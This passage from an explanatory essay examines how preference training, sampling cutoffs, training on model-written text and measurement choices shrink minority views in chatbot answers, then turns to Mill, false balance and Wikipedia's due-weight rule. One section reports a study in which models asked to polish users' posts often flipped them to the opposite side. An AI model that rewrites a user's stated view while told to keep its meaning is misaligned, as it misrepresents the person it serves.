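Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, so losing it did no harm. Less variety among correct answers accounted for only 38% of the reduction on one programming test, but 83% on a test of following instructions. Variety in meaning is also only a rough guide to variety of opinion. On a set of value-laden questions, the reasoning version lost 78% of its variety in meaning, yet its answers still often contradicted one another.

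Olmo 3's last training stage rewards answers that a program can check, and it has no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Raters' misconceptions can't directly affect training on checkable tasks, but this kind of training can still narrow a model. On a set of school mathematics problems, it removed a further 37% of the original variety from the version that answers directly, probably because it favored one correct method over others. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues that under common settings, including a weak penalty and equal rewards for correct answers, the distribution of answers that training aims for is itself concentrated. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that if there is no penalty and the scores differ, the optimal model always gives the single highest-scoring answer.

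### What sampling removes

Sampling can remove a view that survived training. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. Suppose a model gives the four answers these same probabilities.

If the software always takes the likeliest option, every user gets "the minimum wage" as the answer. A common alternative, called top-p or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of options whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen total. If that total is 85%, the first two options aren't enough because they add up to only 75%, so the software keeps the third as well. It drops the fourth and rescales the others to add up to 100%.

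Another setting, temperature, changes the probabilities before any cut. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales them all to sum to 1. Temperatures below 1 shift probability toward whatever was already likely, as a small β does in training. Karouzos and colleagues used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p total of 95%. Applied to the survey in that order, these settings also delete the fourth answer.

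| Answer | Model's probability | Likeliest only | Top-p of 85% | Temperature 0.6, then top-p of 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum wage | 55% | 100% | 61% | 77% |
| Education and training | 20% | 0% | 22% | 14% |
| Basic income | 15% | 0% | 17% | 9% |
| Lower taxes | 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some cutoffs keep the smallest group. The min-p method keeps any option whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top option's. With the fraction set to one-tenth, an option here needs at least 5.5%, so all four remain.

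The example applies most simply to multiple-choice questions, where one letter is the whole answer. In ordinary prose, the software chooses one small piece of text at a time, and a view can begin in many ways, so a cutoff might remove some of those openings and leave others. A single reply can also describe all four policies. If raters prefer that kind of reply, preference training will make it more common, and everyone who asks will see the minority views.

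Training can shrink minority views so much that sampling has little left to remove. If raters favored the four answers in the proportions the survey found, and the reference model gave all four equal probability, the optimum at β = 0.1 would give the minimum wage more than 99.99%. In theory, sampling at a temperature of 10 would restore the original split, but real text becomes incoherent at much lower temperatures. Slocum and colleagues asked a model for a two-sentence story about a doctor, and at a temperature of 1.4 one of the stories ended in fragments of computer code. They stopped at 1.5 in their tests of plain temperature scaling because almost everything beyond that was nonsense.

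### When disagreement is only noise

Whether to restore the minority's share depends on why the raters disagreed. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that giving the majority extra weight can be useful. In one of the datasets they used, raters disagreed 37% of the time, and researchers think much of this was random error. If a 70/30 split arose because 30% of raters clicked the wrong answer, it makes sense to turn it into near-certainty. Condorcet's jury theorem supports this when each judge is right more often than not.

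But a 70/30 split looks the same whether the 30% hold a different value or are the only ones who know that a popular belief is false. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) explains that independent errors matter less as ratings accumulate, while a shift that affects many raters in the same way persists and passes into the reward model. No one has measured how large this effect is in real systems.

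Raters who choose between two answers can't explain their reasons or add conditions, and collecting more choices won't reveal them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analyzed what 1,500 people in 75 countries wrote when asked how an AI system should behave. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, but people meant different things by it. Some wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted to hear unpopular views. Many also distinguished between what a chatbot should do by default and what it should do on request.

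### Ways to keep the minority answer

Slocum and colleagues propose Soft Preference Learning, which splits the penalty into two parts. The usual penalty keeps the chatbot close to the reference model and also keeps its answers spread out, with β controlling both. The new method uses β for closeness and a separate number, α, for spread. The optimum then becomes proportional to

(probability in the reference model)^(β/α) × p^(1/α)

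Setting α equal to β produces the standard result. With α = 1, the raters' shares keep their original proportions, so an 80/20 split stays 80/20 if the reference model assigns the two answers equal probability.

Slocum and colleagues got the best results somewhere between these settings, because answer quality fell when α was too high. Their sample stories used α = 0.2 and β = 0.1. With these values, the formula still turns an 80/20 split into about 99.9% to 0.1%. The minority answer is roughly a thousand times more common than under standard training, but most users would never see it.

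The method helped most when the model had many attempts at a hard problem. On the hardest school mathematics problems, with 128 attempts each, it beat standard training by 10%. Standard training did best on easy and medium problems. The tests used small models with about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so the drawbacks could differ for a leading chatbot.

Proportionality is also a poor goal for facts. If 70% of raters believe a myth, a perfectly proportional chatbot would repeat it to 70% of the people who ask.

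Dierking and colleagues suggest that, for questions where several views are reasonable, the developer specify how often each view should appear and penalize departures from that target during training. A second model identifies the questions that qualify and classifies each answer by the view it expresses. In two preliminary tests, this brought the mix of views closer to the target while ordinary preference training on a different value continued. Choosing the target is difficult because equal shares, the raters' shares and the population's shares would each produce a different chatbot, and the method provides no basis for preferring one of them.

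Another approach is to avoid averaging the preferences of different groups. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom a third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. A single reward model matched the raters' choices 46.9% of the time. Sorting the ratings into three clusters and training a separate reward model on each raised this to 67.9% and narrowed the gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points.

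The comparison is weaker than it looks because the single reward model did worse than guessing, which would have been right about 50% of the time with two answers to choose from. The raters also differed in style rather than beliefs, and the researchers did not use the scores to train a chatbot. Even if the method works with real people, someone still has to decide which group's reward model to apply to a new user.

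Personalization fits a chatbot's answers to each user's own preferences. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that averaged ratings serve an "average user" who doesn't exist. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, training on the average favors directness for everyone. (By Slocum and colleagues' formula, with β = 0.1 and an even-handed reference model, a 60/40 split among raters becomes about 98/2 in the model's answers.) A system could instead learn from a user's past conversations or stated preferences, or train a small add-on to the model for each user.

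Training a chatbot on an individual user's preferences seems well suited to matters of style, and to questions of value when users want help reasoning from their own values. It is much riskier for facts. A teacher who believes in learning styles may prefer answers that endorse them, and a chatbot trained on that teacher's preferences could learn to give such answers. Gârbacea's list of benefits includes education that accommodates "diverse learning styles", although the phrase may only mean that students differ.

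Gârbacea acknowledges that personalization could also trap people in filter bubbles, fix their current values in place or make them easier to manipulate, and proposes personalizing within limits while keeping the same safety rules for everyone. To prevent majority-driven errors, the limits would also have to cover factual accuracy, so someone would still have to decide which claims are settled.

### Training on text that models wrote

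Chatbots' answers end up on web pages, and developers may then collect those pages to train new models. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed that repeating this cycle can cause model collapse, in which each generation of models loses more of the variety in the original text, starting with the rarest material.

A minority view can disappear by chance alone. Suppose one document in 1,000 states a particular view, and a model that has learned the proportions perfectly writes 1,000 new documents. There is a 37% chance that none of them states it. For a view stated in ten documents per 1,000, the chance is only about 0.004%. If the next model trains only on the new documents, it can't learn a view that is missing from them, so the loss is permanent.

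If this continues long enough, only one view is left. Each view's chance of being that one equals its original share, so a view with 20% of the documents has a 20% chance of replacing all the others. Chance alone doesn't favor the majority on average, but preference training and cautious sampling often do, so a loop that included them would probably lose minority views faster.

Shumailov and colleagues tested a small language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text. They trained each generation on text the previous one had produced. Later generations produced more text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, along with some strange text that it would never have produced. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in every round, performance fell only slightly.

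Throwing away all the old text after each round is unrealistic because the web keeps most of its older pages. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, trained small language models on simple children's stories and compared replacing the old data with adding to it. When each round's output replaced the previous data, the models' errors grew, and did so faster at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.0. When the output accumulated alongside the original stories, the errors stayed level or fell.

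Rare material can be lost even when the average result is good. Gerstgrasser and colleagues ran a similar experiment with photographs of faces. The generated faces became less varied even when the researchers kept the original photographs. The faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but details such as glasses seemed to disappear.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight different definitions of model collapse. They concluded that a catastrophic decline is unlikely if developers keep adding to their data. In the simple chance model, with as much text as the web contains, trillions of generations could pass before anyone noticed the start of a total collapse. But they expect future models to lose some rare material, and this milder kind of collapse is the one that matters for minority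 views. They say nobody knows how much will be lost or how quickly.

Developers also add model-written text to training data on purpose, because it can help. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that about 30% high-quality rephrased text with 70% ordinary web text gave the lowest prediction error among the mixtures it tested. That error is also an average, so it doesn't show whether rare views survived the rephrasing.

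Filtering the model-written text is a common safeguard, but its effect depends on what the filter compares the text with. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies organizations that can't pool their data, such as hospital groups. If a hospital keeps only the synthetic records that resemble its own patients, it discards cases that are rare there but common elsewhere. The paper proves that this kind of selection speeds up collapse. Building a shared standard of comparison from several organizations' data, without exchanging the raw records, reduced the damage.

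Using several different models may also help. In *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, Hodel and West (2025) divided a fixed collection of text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 small models, then repeatedly retrained them on their combined output. A single model did best for the first few rounds, but four models did best over ten rounds. Having more models still helped when the researchers replaced 10% of the generated text with original text in each round. The benefit to minority views is an inference, because the study measured how well the models predicted Wikipedia text.

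Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* that communities with little text online have the most to lose. Model-written documents can easily outnumber the few real ones, and collecting more real ones is expensive. Automatic filters may also mistake unusual dialects or spellings for low-quality text and delete them. Jarvis and colleagues draw on theory and related studies, and haven't measured the loss in particular languages. But the mechanism is plausible for something like the poisonous plant that everyone in one district knows about. If only a few pages mention it, a new model could fail to learn about it because a filter removed those pages, or because much of its training text was written by models that left it out.

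## How much variety chatbots show when measured

Training and sampling can both make minority views rarer, so researchers have tried to measure how much variety remains in real models' answers. The result depends heavily on what they count. Suppose a question has three reasonable answers. One chatbot describes all three to everyone who asks, while another picks one at random each time. If you collect 200 replies from each and count the views across all the replies, the two chatbots look equally varied. If you compare the replies with one another, the chatbot that describes all three looks repetitive. Yet someone who asks only once learns about three views from that chatbot and one from the other.

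Variety across repeated answers is different from variety within one answer. Most of the large studies measure variety across repeated answers, but a user usually sees only one answer.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, tested nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs on OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions they took from Pew Research Center polls. They recorded the probability a model gave to each option, which shows how often it would choose that option if asked the question many times. OpinionQA therefore measures how much a model's answers to the same question vary.

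They then compared these probabilities with the answers of US adults as a whole and of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. Many poll questions have options in a natural order, from "A great deal" to "Not at all", so a near miss should count for less than a complete disagreement. The researchers used the Wasserstein distance, which is the least amount of shifting, in steps along the scale, that turns one set of percentages into the other. For a question with N options,

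fit = 1 − distance/(N − 1)

A perfect match scores 1 and the worst possible mismatch scores 0. If everyone in a group answers "A great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that always picks the next option scores 0.67, and a model that always picks "Not at all" scores 0.

A model that always gives the most popular answer scores poorly on this measure. If a group splits 60/40 on a yes-or-no question, a model that always answers yes scores 0.6, while one that answers yes 60% of the time scores 1.

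Across all topics, most of the models matched the US public about as well as Democrats and Republicans match each other on climate change. OpenAI's davinci, which had only been pre-trained, scored 0.77 to 0.79 for how well it matched each of five ideological groups, from very conservative to very liberal. A later model, text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had also trained on human feedback, matched every group less well, scoring 0.72 for liberals and 0.66 for very conservative people. It also put more than 99% of its probability on approving of Joe Biden. Preference training tends to exaggerate majorities in this way.

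All nine models' answers poorly matched the opinions of people aged 65 and over, widowed people and Mormons. Stanford HAI's summary for policymakers, *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), adds people who regularly attend religious services. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group usually improved the match a little, but it remained poor for the same groups. The models' political lean also varied by subject, and some generally liberal models gave conservative answers about religion.

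These 2023 models are obsolete, and OpinionQA covers only US polls in English. But the models that Fulay and colleagues tested in 2025 still leaned liberal on questions without a settled expert view.

Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026), in *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, studied free writing by newer models, including GPT-4.1 mini and a small version of Gemini 2.5. They had the models review books and compared the results with reviews that readers had posted on Goodreads by 2017, before chatbots could have written them. A program sorted the sentences by meaning so the researchers could check whether the models raised the same points as human readers, and equally often. Some models and prompts came close to covering the full range of points, but the rarer ones still came up less often than in the human reviews, so someone who read a single generated review would be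 unlikely to find them.

### Counting distinct claims

A multiple-choice poll can't show which facts a chatbot leaves out. In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measured epistemic diversity, the variety of claims about the world in a set of answers. They tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics. Some were general, such as nuclear weapons, and others were historical events or public figures from 12 countries.

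Each model received the same 200 requests on every topic, such as "write me an essay about" the topic. It answered each request first without retrieval and then with it, which produced 1.7 million answers across all models. Another model, processing three sentences at a time, split these answers into 70 million individual claims, or about 40 per answer.

A program then grouped the claims by meaning, putting two together if each implied the other. "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" belong together. "The Berlin Wall fell in November 1989" implies both, but they don't imply it because they don't mention the month, so under a strict reading it counts as a separate claim. An automated check suggested that the program had wrongly left out about 14% of the claims that might have belonged in a group.

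If pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i, the diversity score is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The expression in parentheses is the entropy, which measures how hard it is to guess the next claim. Taking the exponential turns it back into a number of claims. With four groups, the score works out as follows:

| Shares of the four claims | Diversity score |
|---|---|
| 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% | 4.0 |
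| 50%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 3.1 |
| 85%, 5%, 5%, 5% | 1.8 |
| 97%, 1%, 1%, 1% | 1.2 |

Each of the four rows contains four claims, but in the last row you would nearly always see the same one. A score of 1.8 means the set is about as varied as one with 1.8 equally common claims, and a set with twice the score is twice as varied.

Rare claims keep turning up as a sample grows, so a fair comparison needs samples that are equally complete. Wright and colleagues estimated completeness mainly from the number of claims that appeared exactly once, much as a birdwatcher can estimate how many species she has missed from the number she has seen only once. They then cut the samples down until all were equally complete.

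The score doesn't measure whether answers are true, so a higher score can mean a wider range of knowledge or a wider range of mistakes. If a chatbot invents a different birthday each time it is asked for one, every wrong date raises its score, while repeating a popular myth in every answer lowers it.

Diversity generally rose from one generation of models to the next, except in Alibaba's Qwen family. Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5 made the largest gains. But every model scored lower than the claims on the top web pages (up to 40) from a Google search for the topic. The web pages averaged 3,110, while GPT-5, the highest-scoring model, averaged 2,621. The true gap is probably larger, because the sample of web pages was less complete than the models' samples and the researchers couldn't fully correct for this.

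Few people would read 40 web pages or ask a chatbot about the same topic in 200 ways, so the comparison shows what a large number of people would see collectively. Wright and colleagues pooled the claims from all the answers, so the scores don't show whether one GPT-5 answer contains more or fewer distinct claims than one web page.

Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones. Answering from memory, small models scored about 1,130, medium-sized ones about 910 and large ones about 720. Wright and colleagues suggest that large models memorize more and so return to the same material however you phrase the request. Small models may also score higher because they make more factual mistakes, since each new mistake counts as another claim. The study didn't measure accuracy, so its results can't separate these explanations.

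Retrieval raised the average score from about 940 to about 1,600, with the largest gains on topics related to the United States, India, Russia, France and China. A chatbot that searches the web can only pass on the variety that its search engine finds. The researchers ran their searches from the United States, and retrieval helped most where those searches found the most varied pages (a correlation of 0.73).

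Wright and colleagues matched the claims to Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language for eight countries to see whose knowledge the models were using. In five countries, the answers reflected the English articles significantly more than the local ones, and in none did they reflect the local articles significantly more. The researchers asked all their questions in English, so the results describe what an English speaker would learn. They also left out topics without a reasonably developed English Wikipedia article, which excludes anything like the local knowledge of a poisonous plant, where the gap could well be wider.

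### Why *Artificial Hivemind* looks bleaker

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) reported that chatbots repeat themselves and one another. They took 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as a request for a motto or a product description, and collected 50 answers to each from 25 models. A program turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning. Two lists have a similarity close to 1 when the answers are nearly the same.

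When a model answered the same request repeatedly, its answers had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Two Qwen models produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models mostly compared it to a river.

This is consistent with the rise that Wright and colleagues found, because the two studies tested different things. Jiang and colleagues repeated each request word for word 50 times, while Wright and colleagues used 200 different requests per topic. A model can become more varied across wordings while still repeating itself when the wording stays the same. *Artificial Hivemind* also included many requests for creative writing, which Wright and colleagues excluded.

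The two studies also used different comparisons. Wright and colleagues compared models with earlier models and with web pages. For scale, Jiang and colleagues reported that answers to unrelated requests had a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but acknowledged that this wasn't a matched baseline.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, used the original answers to make a fairer comparison. They paired answers that expressed different ideas but had the same topic and a similar length and tone, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. These pairs typically had a similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them were above 0.8. Pairs in the original study were above 0.8 two to three times as often. Some repetition therefore remains after this correction, but much less than the comparison with unrelated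 requests suggests.

Nobody knows how varied people's answers to the same requests would be. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd might well do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a few answers from paid participants but didn't use them because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

They also tested 15 newer models on metaphors about 12 subjects. Answers from the same model still had an average similarity of 0.805, so the newer models were not noticeably less repetitive by this measure.

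Their 750 metaphors about time show how much the two kinds of variety can differ. The river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. Using the same measure as Wright and colleagues, the exponential of entropy, they calculated that the whole set was as varied as about 6.2 equally common metaphors. But 132 of the answers listed several metaphors, and most of these lists came from five models. Among the answers that gave only one metaphor, the figure fell to 1.9, and 85% used the river. Most of the variety was inside the lists, so a user who got a single metaphor saw little of it.

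Users can get less common answers by asking for them. When Schaeffer and colleagues told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and the researchers didn't check whether the metaphors were any good.

*Artificial Hivemind* also tested reward models, which score answers during a chatbot's training. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people rate each of several hundred answers and compared the average ratings with the reward models' scores. The scores matched the ratings less well for answers that people disagreed about. If providers' own reward models have the same weakness, they are less reliable on questions where a minority's preferences matter.

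### What a single summary leaves out

A summary of public opinion is a good test of variety within one answer, because everyone who reads it sees the same text. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models on summarizing 3,000 opinions from people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. To look more closely at minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions each on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives. They asked the participants whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the country.

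Each model summarized all 1,000 opinions on a question. A judge model, which the researchers had trained on people's ratings of earlier summaries, then scored from 0 to 1 how well the summary represented each opinion. Opinions from people who considered themselves in the minority scored lower with every model. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs but only about 0.02 on AI. By comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst of the 18 models differed by about 0.07 in the main test.

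People can be wrong about whether they're in the minority, so the researchers also used a program to find opinions that were unlike the others on the same side or theme. These scored 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. When the researchers picked opinions at random instead, the difference was only 0.001 to 0.002, so the size of the groups doesn't explain the gaps.

The two methods picked out mostly different people, with less than 10% overlap. Some participants who felt outnumbered had a common opinion, such as being unsure what tariffs would do. Someone who thought tariffs were good because they restart conversations about race didn't realize this view was unusual.

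The judge is the weakest part of the study. Its scores correlated with people's ratings at only about 0.48, although the best general-purpose model it was compared with reached only about 0.20. A low score also doesn't show whether a summary left an opinion out, mentioned it briefly or put it in words the judge didn't recognize. A summary that gave every opinion space in proportion to its support would still cover rare opinions less, so a gap between common and rare opinions isn't proof of unfairness.

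### When a rewrite changes sides

Many people ask chatbots to improve something they have already written, in which case the chatbot only has to keep the user's view. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 13 contested topics. The models were told to keep the user's voice and meaning while either polishing old Twitter posts or turning one-sentence arguments into posts. Five classifiers then jointly scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

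In the main analysis, the researchers dropped every rewrite that switched to the opposite side of the issue, because a user probably wouldn't post it. The remaining rewrites still usually moved in a consistent direction. Gemma-3-12b, a small open model from Google, moved Twitter posts toward the "in favor" side on five of six topics, all but atheism.

The rewrites that changed sides were often numerous, as these results for Gemma-3-12b and OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna show:

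| Topic | Gemma: against to in favor | Gemma: in favor to against | GPT: against to in favor | GPT: in favor to against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 61% | 0.4% | 19% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 57% | 6% | 15% | 0.6% |
| Gun control | 32% | 0.2% | 21% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 22% | 2% | 11% |

Most US adults favor the death penalty, but the rewrites moved its supporters toward opposing it far more often than they moved opponents toward supporting it, so the models didn't simply move people toward the majority view.

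Some of these changes are obvious without a classifier. One post tagged as calling climate change a hoax came back with a hashtag calling for climate action, and a post that called abortion murder came back labeled pro-choice. But the overall rates depend on imperfect classifiers, which correctly judged 82% of the human posts about feminism and 93% of the arguments about the death penalty. The classifiers might also mistake a politer tone for support, since polishing a hostile post removes much of its hostility. As a check, Tsirtsis and colleagues told Gemma to adopt various political outlooks, and the scores moved as expected, which suggests that the classifiers respond to opinions. The researchers didn't test whether real users would notice or accept the changes.

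Each rewrite is a single answer to a single person, but if many people use the same tool, small shifts in the same direction can reduce the variety of opinion on a whole platform. Tsirtsis and colleagues modeled this with a network in which people partly keep their original opinions and partly adopt those they read. In a simple version where everyone uses the tool, the eventual shift in average opinion equals the average shift from one round of rewriting multiplied by

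(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

Here λ is the weight people keep on their original opinion, and m is the share of the distance between an opinion and the language model's neutral point that remains after a rewrite. With λ = 0.2 and m = 0.9, the eventual shift is about 2.9 times the initial one. In simulations on a map of real Twitter connections, where 60% of users had Gemma edit every post about abortion, it was up to 8.9 times the initial shift. Both figures come from a model of how opinions spread, and nobody has measured such a shift on a real platform.

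A provider's instructions can also change the balance of views within one answer. Tsirtsis and colleagues recreated a feature on X, formerly Twitter, in which the chatbot Grok explains a post in three short points. They used X's published instructions and 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life. For the pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's points supported the post and 10% opposed it. For the pro-life posts, more than half of the points supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed the instructions one at a time. Without the instruction to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary", the difference between the two sides was no longer statistically significant.

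## How much space a minority view deserves

Whoever told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives if necessary" had to decide how much space to give minority views. Measuring the variety of views can't settle that, because it only shows how often each view appears. People argued about this question long before chatbots existed, mostly in connection with censorship, newspapers and encyclopedias.

### Mill's arguments

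In *On Liberty* (1859), the best-known defense of unpopular opinions, John Stuart Mill argued against silencing people by law or social pressure. A chatbot that leaves out a view silences nobody, since the people who hold it can still publish and the user can still look it up. So it isn't obvious that Mill's arguments apply.

Mill's first argument is that the silenced opinion may be true. Anyone who silences it assumes that they can't be mistaken, and confident majorities have often been wrong. Mill considered the objection that governments have to act on their best judgment when they levy taxes or go to war, so they may as well do so when they suppress dangerous errors. He answered that we are entitled to act on a belief only because other people have been free to attack it and have failed, so suppressing the attacks removes the reason for confidence.

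Leaving a view out doesn't assume infallibility in this way. A teacher with an hour to explain the solar system can skip the flat Earth without claiming she could never be wrong. But Mill also wanted the means of correcting a mistake "kept constantly at hand", and a user who has never heard of a view won't know to look for it. The problem is worse if several popular chatbots omit the same view, which is likely given how much their errors overlap. Still, the argument only requires that people can find the view. A chatbot that gives the usual answer but presents the dissent fairly when asked mostly meets this requirement. Dierking and colleagues trained models until the models could no longer give the opposing answer on request, and those models would not meet it.

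Mill's second argument is that even a mistaken opinion often contains part of the truth that the popular opinion lacks. He thought the eighteenth-century admirers of civilization were closer to the truth than their critic Rousseau, but had overlooked truths that Rousseau saw, such as the value of a simple life. The danger Mill described was "the quiet suppression of half" of the truth, and a one-sided chatbot could bring that about without forbidding anything. On open political questions, such as how to combine liberty with discipline, Mill thought that whichever side is in the minority deserves extra encouragement, because people are neglecting its concerns. That would give it more than a proportional share of the space.

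Mill's premise that minority views often contain a neglected part of the truth is much weaker for simple factual claims. He applied it to subjects "not palpable to sense", and the belief that the Earth is flat contains no neglected truth.

The remaining argument is that people who never hear a true belief challenged will hold it as a prejudice, forgetting the reasons for it and eventually what it means. (Mill counted these as two losses, which makes four grounds in all.) A teacher who has only heard that learning styles are "a myth" has no reply to a colleague who says that pupils obviously differ. If she knows what result the theory predicts, and that most tests haven't found it, she can explain why the colleague's observation doesn't support the theory.

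Mill made an exception for mathematics, where all the arguments are on one side. He also welcomed the growing number of settled questions and asked only for "some contrivance" to replace the missing opponents. A chatbot could be a decent substitute, since it can argue for most positions on request. But Mill insisted that people should hear opposing arguments from someone who believes them, and a chatbot's imitation may leave out whatever matters most to the people who hold the view. In *Pressing Matters*, Ramsoomair (2025) also worries that chatbots reduce what the philosopher José Medina calls epistemic friction, the productive tension between people who see things differently. Ramsoomair argues that chatbots smooth away the disagreements that show people what they have misunderstood, which gives a reason to expect harm but does not measure it.

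None of these arguments requires equal space. For a settled question, a sentence on the best objection and another on why it fails might be enough.

### False balance

Giving a minority view more space can also mislead people. If an article quotes two experts who disagree and gives them equal space, many readers will conclude that experts are evenly divided. This is false balance, which means presenting two sides as equally supported when the evidence favors one.

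*Balance as bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined coverage of global warming in four leading US newspapers from 1988 to 2002. In a random sample of 636 news stories, 340 dealt with whether humans contribute to warming. Scientists largely agreed that they do, but more than half of these stories gave roughly equal attention to the claim that natural variation explained all the warming. The earliest coverage mostly followed the scientists, but balanced stories became the norm from 1990, as the issue became more political and a small group of skeptics gained influence.

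McAllister, Daly and colleagues (2021), in *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat*, later examined 2,662 relevant articles from 17 newspapers in five English-speaking countries. The results were very different:

| How the article treated the causes of warming | US newspapers, 1988–2002 | Five countries, 2005–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Human causes only | 6% | Under 1% |
| Mainly human causes | 35% | 90% |
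| Both sides equally | 53% | 6% |
| Mainly doubt about human causes | 6% | 4% |

The two studies aren't perfectly comparable, because the later one included letters and opinion pieces and defined its categories a little differently. But these differences can't explain such a large drop, and the 2004 figure no longer describes these newspapers fairly.

A rule of equal time also rewards anyone who can make a dispute look bigger than it is. Boykoff and Boykoff describe a plan, leaked in 1998, by a group that included oil companies and trade associations. The group proposed to recruit scientists who shared the industry's views and train them in public relations, with a media budget of $600,000. It would have measured success partly by the percentage of news articles that raised questions about climate science. A chatbot that gave views space according to how much text supported them would be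 open to the same tactic, and text now takes very little effort to produce.

*The Media and Climate Change* (2005), from the blog Inkstain, makes two good objections to Boykoff and Boykoff's 2004 study. Polls had repeatedly found that the US public accepted the scientific consensus anyway. The study also measured what newspapers printed, so it couldn't show how many readers the coverage misled.

Inkstain's *boykoff revisited* (2008) agrees that journalists had misrepresented the science, but objects that Boykoff and Boykoff's study confused this with the separate question of what to do about warming. On that question, the study found that 78% of 367 stories balanced cautious or voluntary measures against urgent or mandatory ones, and it treated this as bias too. But how quickly to cut emissions depends partly on how people weigh costs, risks and fairness, so giving several answers similar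 space isn't necessarily false balance. A chatbot asked about climate policy should state the science plainly and reserve balanced treatment for the policy choices.

### Due weight and the sources it counts

Wikipedia's editors try to avoid false balance with a rule they call due weight. An article should give each significant view space in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, whatever the public or the editors believe. Weight includes the level of detail, the placement and the choice of pictures as well as the number of words. Views held by tiny minorities usually get no space except in articles about those views. The article on the Earth, for example, doesn't mention that some people today think it is flat. An article about that belief can describe it at length, as long as it makes the majority view clear.

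This approach would work fairly well for a chatbot, with a follow-up question replacing the separate article. It keeps out popular myths that reliable sources reject, even if most of the public believes them.

But following the rule also means repeating any errors in the sources. Waubonsee library's *The ‘Undue Weight’ of Truth on Wikipedia* presents a scholar's complaint about trying to correct the article on the Haymarket case, the trial that followed an 1886 bombing at a Chicago labor rally. Another editor objected that the scholar was replacing the majority of sources with a minority view. According to the scholar, historians had been publishing the same ideas for more than a century, and the latest bibliography had 1,530 entries. If later historians relied on earlier ones, those entries represent far fewer than 1,530 independent judgments.

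The same thing could happen with learning styles. Counting the papers that Newton found would give most of the space to endorsements, although hardly any of those papers tested the claim. It would be better to give more weight to sources that examined the evidence than to those that took the claim for granted, but that requires more expertise than counting.

The editor's position was reasonable, even if the scholar was right about Haymarket. Volunteers can't check the trial records whenever someone says the experts are wrong, and many of the people who say so are mistaken. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, wrote in 2003 that a view held by an extremely small minority doesn't belong in the encyclopedia, even if it is true and you can prove it. It has to appear in reliable sources first. A chatbot has more freedom because it can describe the new evidence and add that most historians haven't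 accepted it.

### People missing from the sources

Some views are rare in published sources because of who holds them. The philosopher Miranda Fricker introduced the term *epistemic injustice* in 2007 for unfair treatment of people as sources of knowledge, and distinguished two kinds.

In testimonial injustice, listeners give a speaker too little credibility because of prejudice about who the speaker is. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed, 2024) uses the example of Flint, Michigan, where officials repeatedly dismissed residents' complaints about discolored, foul-smelling tap water. Academic researchers later found alarming levels of lead in the water.

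Hermeneutical injustice occurs when a society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of an experience. For example, where hardly anyone understands gender variance, a transgender person may struggle to explain their situation to a doctor, and the doctor may misinterpret what they say.

Kay and colleagues describe four ways in which generative AI can add to these problems:

- It can repeat prejudices from its training text to a very large audience.
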